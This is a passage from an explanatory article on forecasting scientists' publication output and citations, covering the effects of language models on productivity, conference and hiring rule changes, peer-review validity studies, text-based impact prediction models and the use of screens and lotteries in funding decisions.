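The last column divides credit for each paper among its authors. Leibel gives the first author the most, the last author the second most, and those in between progressively less. On a paper with four authors, the shares in order are about 52%, 15%, 6% and 27%. By this measure, output hardly changed in most fields. The rise in chemistry disappeared under other reasonable methods, but the fall in the life sciences remained.

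The main analysis also covers only survivors, people who published for at least ten years. When Leibel lowered the minimum to five years, the evidence for a decline became stronger. The shares also depend on the assumption that everyone listed did some work. If unearned authorship had become much more common, the shares would be misleading, but Leibel knows of no evidence that it has.

Author lists have grown longer since the late 1990s. If every co-author gets full credit, a forecaster who uses researchers from that period as the comparison group will predict too few papers for people starting now. If the forecasts are too low with full credit but about right with shared credit, longer author lists are the likely cause.

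### Papers written with language models

Language models have made papers quicker to write, though some researchers have gained more than others. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of abstracts from about two million preprints to estimate when each author had started using a language model. After starting, users posted about 36% more papers on the main server for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% more on the one for biology and 60% more on the one for social science. The gain ranged from 24% to 89%, depending on the server and the author's background, and was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom don't write in their first language.

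The method may exaggerate the gain in output, because someone who posts many papers has more chances to be identified as a language model user. The study also found that polished writing has become a poor guide to quality. More complex prose was associated with better peer review results among papers written without a language model, but with worse results among papers written with one.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences. Across 41.3 million natural science papers, researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. These figures don't measure the effect of using a language model, because the study covers decades of AI methods, including machine learning for data analysis, and early adopters may have been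 more productive or better funded to begin with.

Both studies mostly describe models that helped with writing and analysis. Newer models can also supply the central idea, and this is already affecting theoretical computer science. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the increase to AI tools that let people make progress on important open problems without understanding them, and it predicts many more mediocre papers. If the conference accepts about as many papers as before, each will have been chosen from about twice as many submissions, but the submissions will be weaker on average, so it isn't yet clear whether an acceptance in 2027 means more or less than one in 2025.

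### What conferences and committees have changed

STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, now limits each author to five submissions. The Computational Complexity blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) warns that the limit might hurt students whose adviser is very active. If the adviser has already used all five places, a student's joint paper with the adviser has to wait, and the student's short publication list then reflects the adviser's choices.

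Hiring may change in a similar way. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly how well candidates understand the work, for example by having them explain it at a blackboard. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, notes that many European committees and funders already judge people on a few chosen papers.

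The limit removes the direct reward for a long list, but people who write more still have an advantage, because they have more papers to choose from. Suppose one candidate has 6 papers and another has 30, and the quality of each candidate's papers is spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile. The best three papers will average about the 71st percentile for the first candidate and about the 94th for the second. Testing candidates' understanding should reduce this advantage, at least for those who generated 30 papers and can explain few of them.

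The rules will also change what people try to produce. Huiberts says applicants for such jobs care only about their top three papers. If that attitude spreads, a model fitted to people who competed on the number of papers will predict too many. Harlev asks mathematics departments to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they will reward (*Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, 2026). Until they do, applicants have to guess, and different guesses will produce records that are hard to compare.

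### Testing a model built on older careers

A forecasting model fitted to older careers can wrongly predict how many papers researchers will write, how they will rank, or both. Suppose it predicts ten papers for one researcher and eight for another. If language models raise both totals by 36%, the researchers will write about 14 and 11, so the forecast ranks them correctly but underestimates both totals. If the first researcher gains 24% and the second 89%, the lowest and highest figures from Kusumegi and colleagues, they will write about 12 and 15, and the forecast will also rank them in the wrong order.

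The forecaster can tell which of these is happening by running the test on old records described earlier for two periods. One run predicts output for 2023 to 2026 from records as they stood at the end of 2022. The other predicts output for 2015 to 2018, before language models were common, from records as they stood at the end of 2014. If the later predictions are too low on average and the earlier ones are not, the level has shifted. If the predicted and actual rankings also agree less in the later run, past output has become a weaker guide to who will publish most. A similar comparison in the study of software developers was inconclusive.

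Finding the cause takes more information, because author lists and hiring rules have also been changing. The forecaster would need to know who used AI, when they started and what they used it for. The disclosures that STOC asks for could supply some of this. But Fortnow expects authors to word them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge people. The most reliable disclosures may therefore be those written before that happens.

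## Using forecasts to choose people

Suppose a funder has 10 fellowships and 100 applicants, and wants the 10 people whose later work will be cited most. It ranks the applicants by forecast and funds the top 10. The table shows how well this works at different correlations between forecast and outcome, assuming that both follow a bell curve. (Citations do so only roughly, and only after taking logarithms.)

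| Correlation | Future top 10 among the 10 funded | Chance of funding the future number one | Chance that the 10th-ranked applicant does better than the 11th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure chance) | 1.0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 29% | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 73% | 52% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the funder finds about three of the future top 10 and rejects the other seven, while a lottery would find one. Few panels should expect to do much better. Hirsch's correlation of 0.60 with citations to new work came from physicists in one subfield at the same career stage, and most panels assess a more mixed group of applicants with shorter records.

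The funder is better at choosing a group with a high average score than at identifying the best individual applicants. The average score of the 10 people it picks will be 0.86 standard deviations above the average for all applicants, which is half the gain from a perfect forecast. In this model, the share of the possible gain always equals the forecast's correlation, so even a correlation of 0.3 gives 30% of it.

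A funder can use forecasts to defend most of its ranking of applicants but not the exact cut-off, because the forecasts barely distinguish the applicants on either side of it. If it funds 10 of 100 applicants, the 10th and 11th forecasts typically differ by about 0.06 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5 between forecast and outcome, the expected difference in outcome is half that, or 0.03 standard deviations. If the applicants' later output has a standard deviation of five papers, the 10th should write about a seventh of a paper more than the 11th. The 10th has a 57% chance of doing better than the 20th, and the first has an 85% chance of doing better than the 50th.

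### What reviewers add to the record

Most funders rely on expert reviewers, who read both the applicant's record and the proposal. If reviewers' scores predict later results only because reviewers favour people with strong records, a formula could do the same job at much lower cost.

*External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018) reviews 48 studies that compare funding decisions or review scores with measures of the applicants' work. In the largest, Li and Agha (2015) examined 137,215 research project grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded from 1980 to 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, and the citations to those papers up to 2013. NIH panels give each application a percentile score, and lower scores are better.

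Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with about 20% fewer citations. The gap shrank to 15% after they adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, citations and highly cited papers, and it barely changed when they also adjusted for experience, earlier grants and institution. After all these adjustments, the worse score was also associated with 7% fewer papers and 19% fewer papers in the top 1% by citations.

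So the reviewers knew something that the publication record didn't contain. It may have been the quality of the idea, but they also knew who the applicants were and could have relied on things that paper counts miss, such as a reputation for careful experiments. The study can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't prove that reading the proposals helped.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and drew a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variance in citations. If one grant came from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, using the scores to guess which was more cited would be right 54% of the time. The median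 score was 9 in the more-cited half and 10 in the less-cited half. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions do. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations. An effect of that size is easy to detect in more than 100,000 grants and adds up to many citations over a whole budget, but it gives an official almost no help in choosing between two good applications.

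### Why studies of winners find weak correlations

Both analyses covered only funded grants, which makes any score look less predictive than it is, an effect called *restriction of range*. In the fellowship example, a correlation of 0.5 among all 100 applicants falls to about 0.23 among the 10 who win fellowships, because their forecasts are all high and nearly equal while their outcomes vary almost as much as everyone else's.

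*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives an example from pilot training. A screening test correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but only at 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The bell-curve model predicts a correlation of about 0.34 for that group, so something besides the narrower range of scores probably contributed to the drop. The NIH is about as selective. It funded 17.4% of 39,337 new applications in 2007 and 2008, and 97% of the funded applications had scores of 30 or better.

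Lindner and Nakamura, who both worked at the NIH, describe two further problems that would weaken the correlation between scores and results even if the reviewers had judged perfectly. Officials chose about 15% of the funded applications out of order, because they saw something in them that the score didn't reflect. They also negotiated changes before releasing the money, particularly for applications with worse scores, so the project that produced the papers was sometimes better than the one the reviewers had scored.

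Even after correcting for restriction of range, however, the scores are weak predictors. The 54% that Fang and colleagues found corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 among applications in the top 20%. Under the bell-curve model, this implies a correlation of about 0.19 among all applications. The true figure may be higher, since they didn't adjust citations for field or year.

Gallo and Glisson's review fits this explanation. Of the 34 studies that included unfunded applicants, 31 found that review decisions had at least some predictive value, compared with 10 of the 14 that didn't include them. But comparing winners with rejected applicants creates another problem, because the grant money itself may have improved the winners' later results. The studies of applicants near a funding line suggest that the money often has little effect on later papers. *The effects of an early career international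 mobility grant on scientific performance*, on a Dutch scheme, likewise found no significant effect on output or citations.

### Following the people who were rejected

Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Past performance, peer review, and project selection*, examined grant decisions by the Dutch research council for the economic and social sciences. The council distinguished applicants with above-average records from those with below-average ones. Among the above-average applicants, however, past performance did not correlate with getting a grant. According to Gallo and Glisson's summary, the best rejected applicants had more citations than the funded ones.

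In a later study, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015) followed 260 applicants for early-career grants from the same field for 8 to 10 years. According to Gallo and Glisson, the funded applicants did better than the rejected applicants as a whole, but no better than the best-performing rejected applicants. The funded applicants were also more likely to get academic positions, which may be partly because of the grant.

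How damaging this is to the panels depends on how the "best" rejected applicants are chosen. In the fellowship example, about seven of the future top 10 are among the 90 people turned down. If the 10 most successful of those 90 were picked afterwards, they would have done far better than the winners, even if the funder's forecasts correlated with outcomes at 0.5. The comparison is fair only if it picks rejected applicants using what the panel could have known at the time, such as their records.

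*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026), the newest study of rejections, follows papers instead of people. It uses 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes every reviewer's score, even for rejected papers, and most of these papers later appeared somewhere and could collect citations. Wang asked which of them the conference should have accepted if it had had room for 10% more papers each year.

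A "golden ticket" lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. A Danish foundation has used such a scheme since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Supporters argue that averaging scores leads panels to reject unusual work that one expert believes in. Wang tested a similar rule on rejected papers, ranking them by how far the top score stood out from the others. But the papers this rule picked were later cited about as much as papers drawn by lottery. Picking the papers with the next-highest average scores gave results that were 7.75 citation percentiles higher.

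Reviewers' average scores were thus informative even among papers they had rejected, whereas studies of funded grants don't cover rejected applications. The result is limited because Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and because the reviewers were judging finished work. A grant panel has to judge work that doesn't exist yet, and a hiring panel usually has less than a proposal to go on.

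### Predicting impact from the text

Reading is slow, so several groups have trained language models to estimate from a paper's text how much it will be cited. These estimates would be most useful for new papers, because early citations are already informative for older ones. *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2025) confirmed this for Italian publications over 11 years. Six of Ana's ten papers, and six of Ben's, are still too new for their early citations to be informative.

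In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) collected nearly three million preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computing, and trained a model on about eight years of them at a time. The model uses only each paper's title, abstract and date. For papers from early 2021, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations over the next five years. In a separate test on papers from early 2024, the 5% it ranked highest accounted for 37% of the total citation impact over two years.

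A correlation of 0.62 is impressive for a model given no information about the authors, but some of it comes from identifying each paper's subject. Li and Jacobson chose not to adjust citations for field, so a model that had learned only that machine-learning papers get more citations than pure mathematics papers would already score well above zero. This does not help a panel comparing two people in the same specialty. An earlier model that Li and Jacobson describe reached 0.44 when tested only on computational linguistics papers.

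*SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by comparing papers from the same field and year. In each pair, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and the model had to identify the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best model, a small one trained for the task, was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Real choices would often be harder, because the test leaves out pairs with similar citation counts and papers with fewer than 10 citations.

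Some of those answers may also come from memory. The papers date from 2001 to 2020, and the models learned from later text that may discuss the famous papers. Models trained for the task picked a laureate's prizewinning paper over another of the laureate's papers about 90% of the time, but the prize had already made that paper famous. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not purely measure forecasting. The general-purpose models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

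Neither study tested forecasts for individual researchers. A model might correctly predict that Ana's latest paper will be widely cited because its topic is fashionable, but that would be of little help in predicting what she will write in 2030. To test whether the text of papers improves forecasts about researchers, someone could score the recent papers of a few thousand researchers with a model trained only on text and citations from before the forecast date. They would then check whether adding the scores improves a forecast of those researchers' later papers that already uses past productivity and citations. If it does, the next step would be to check whether the scores still help for people who change topic.

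An abstract also contains only the authors' claims, so a reader can't tell from it whether they are right. Specialists who read the whole paper can check the argument and ask the applicant about it. If panels used text scores, applicants could write their abstracts to suit the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn against using such scores to decide on hiring, funding or promotion.

### Testing a forecast

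A panel can find out how accurate its forecasts are if it writes them down before the outcome is known. For each applicant, it might record the chance of publishing at least one top-decile paper between 2027 and 2031, along with the date of the forecast, the definition of the field and the citation window. The forecasters should keep their forecasts from the people making the decision, because a high forecast may help an applicant win funding, which may in turn help make the forecast come true. The panel also has to follow everyone it rejected and count those who stop publishing as having no top-decile paper.

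Because results take years to arrive, the forecaster should first run the test described earlier on old records, holding back a later group of applicants to check the method. Li and Jacobson did this for papers. To predict citations for papers from early 2021, they trained the model on citations received by then. When they repeated the test for other years, accuracy held steady up to 2019 but fell for papers from 2020 to 2023, apparently because the mix of fields had changed. Splitting the papers at random would probably have hidden the drop.

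The forecaster should then score the ranking and the stated probabilities separately, because a method can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose a method picked 20 of 100 past applicants as strong. Ten of the 100 later published a top-decile paper, and 6 of those 10 were among the method's picks. The table compares three ways of assigning probabilities to these applicants.

| Forecast | Chance given to the 20 | Chance given to the other 80 | Pairs in the right order | Average squared error |
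|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for everyone | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.090 |
| Cautious | 30% | 5% | 72% | 0.080 |
| Overconfident | 80% | 1% | 72% | 0.131 |

The fourth column shows how often the successful applicant had the higher forecast, across all pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, with ties counting as half. The last column is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. The cautious and overconfident forecasts rank people identically, but the overconfident one gave an 80% chance to a group in which 30% succeeded, and its Brier score is worse than if it had given everyone the base rate. A panel that only needs a ranking could use either forecast, but a funder that used the overconfident one to predict how many of its 20 strongest applicants would succeed would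 expect 16 successes when there would be 6.

The forecaster should also compare the method with a simple forecast from past rates, tested on the same people. The simple forecast of output is the applicant's papers per year over the past five years, multiplied by the number of years being forecast. The simple forecast of the share of top-decile papers is the applicant's past share, shrunk towards the average for similar researchers. If a complicated model isn't more accurate than the simple forecast on the later group, the panel should use the simple one, which it can also explain to a rejected applicant.

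One round of awards is too small to compare two forecasting methods. Among 100 applicants, a method with a correlation of 0.5 should find 3.2 of the future top 10, and one with a correlation of 0.3 should find 2.2, but luck could easily reverse that order. Telling the two apart by counting hits would take more than ten such rounds. Scoring all the pairs is more efficient because it uses every applicant, not only those at the top.

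### How panels should use forecasts

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which grew out of a 2012 meeting of journal editors and publishers, asks institutions and funders not to use journal-based measures, such as the impact factor, when they hire, promote or fund people. The best reason, given earlier, is that a journal's average is a poor proxy for the citations of any one paper. DORA does not object in the same way to citations of a researcher's own papers, so a panel could forecast from those citations and still comply. The 2012 formula for forecasting the h-index would fit badly with DORA, however, because it gives extra points for papers in five prominent journals.

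The Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment goes further by committing its signatories, many of whom have joined the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), to assessing research mainly by qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre and numbers in a supporting role. They also agree to stop using the h-index and journal impact factor inappropriately. The strongest argument for this position is that citations may be the wrong thing to forecast. Lindner and Nakamura argue that rewarding citations encourages scientists to chase striking results, many of which turn out to be exaggerated or wrong. If so, a panel would choose the wrong people even if it forecast citations accurately.

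The weakness of relying on judgement is that panels disagree. Wang cites a study by Graves and colleagues (2011) that estimated how the results for 2,705 Australian grant applications would have changed with different reviewers. Of the 620 funded applications, 59% would sometimes have been rejected, and only 9% of all the applications would always have been funded.

Advocates of screening by record want to use numbers first and judgement afterwards, as Sajindra and Ó Colgáin propose for Irish grants. The main attraction is that a screen takes little effort and applies the same published rule to every applicant, which leaves reviewers more time for the applications that remain. Poggi, Ciancarini and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the results of evaluation procedures of academics*, suggest a first screening of this kind for Italy's national qualification for professors. They trained a model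 on the CVs of 59,149 candidates, and it predicted the committees' verdicts fairly well, even with only 15 pieces of information about each person. This shows that a model can imitate committees that had already been given three citation and publication indicators for each candidate, but not that the model or the committees pick people who do better work later.

How many of the best applicants a screen loses depends mostly on how strict it is. In the fellowship example, with a correlation of 0.5, a screen that keeps the top 50 of 100 applicants retains about eight of the future top 10. Keeping 30 retains six or seven, and keeping only 10 retains three. Keeping 50 therefore halves the reading and loses few of the best applicants, provided that reviewers can recognise them among the 50. The screen should also allow for career breaks and other ways a record can mislead, or it will reject some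 people because of errors in the data.

Fang and Casadevall, in *Research Funding* (2016), argue for a modified lottery, in which reviewers identify the applications worth funding and a draw then decides among them. They favour this mainly because reviewers can't predict which of the good applications will be most productive, so ranking them precisely wastes effort. Fang and colleagues suggest a draw among the top 20%. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery of this kind for one scheme, and that scheme's applicants favour the draw by about two to one, according to a survey that Wang cites.

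Some direct evidence suggests that the exact position of the funding cutoff matters little. Extra money from a US stimulus law let one NIH institute fund 165 grants that would normally have fallen below the cutoff. According to Wang's account, their citations per dollar did not clearly differ from those of 458 grants that had met it.

How much a funder loses by using a lottery depends on how many people are in it. Suppose the funder with 10 fellowships gives five to its highest-ranked applicants and draws the other five at random from those ranked 6th to 15th. With a correlation of 0.5, it loses about 4% of what it would have gained by following the ranking for all 10. If it drew all 10 names from the full 100, it would lose the whole gain. Wang's results are consistent with this, since average review scores did better than a lottery among all the rejected papers. A lottery among applicants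 near the cutoff would also let the funder measure what its money achieves, because the winners and losers would differ only by chance.
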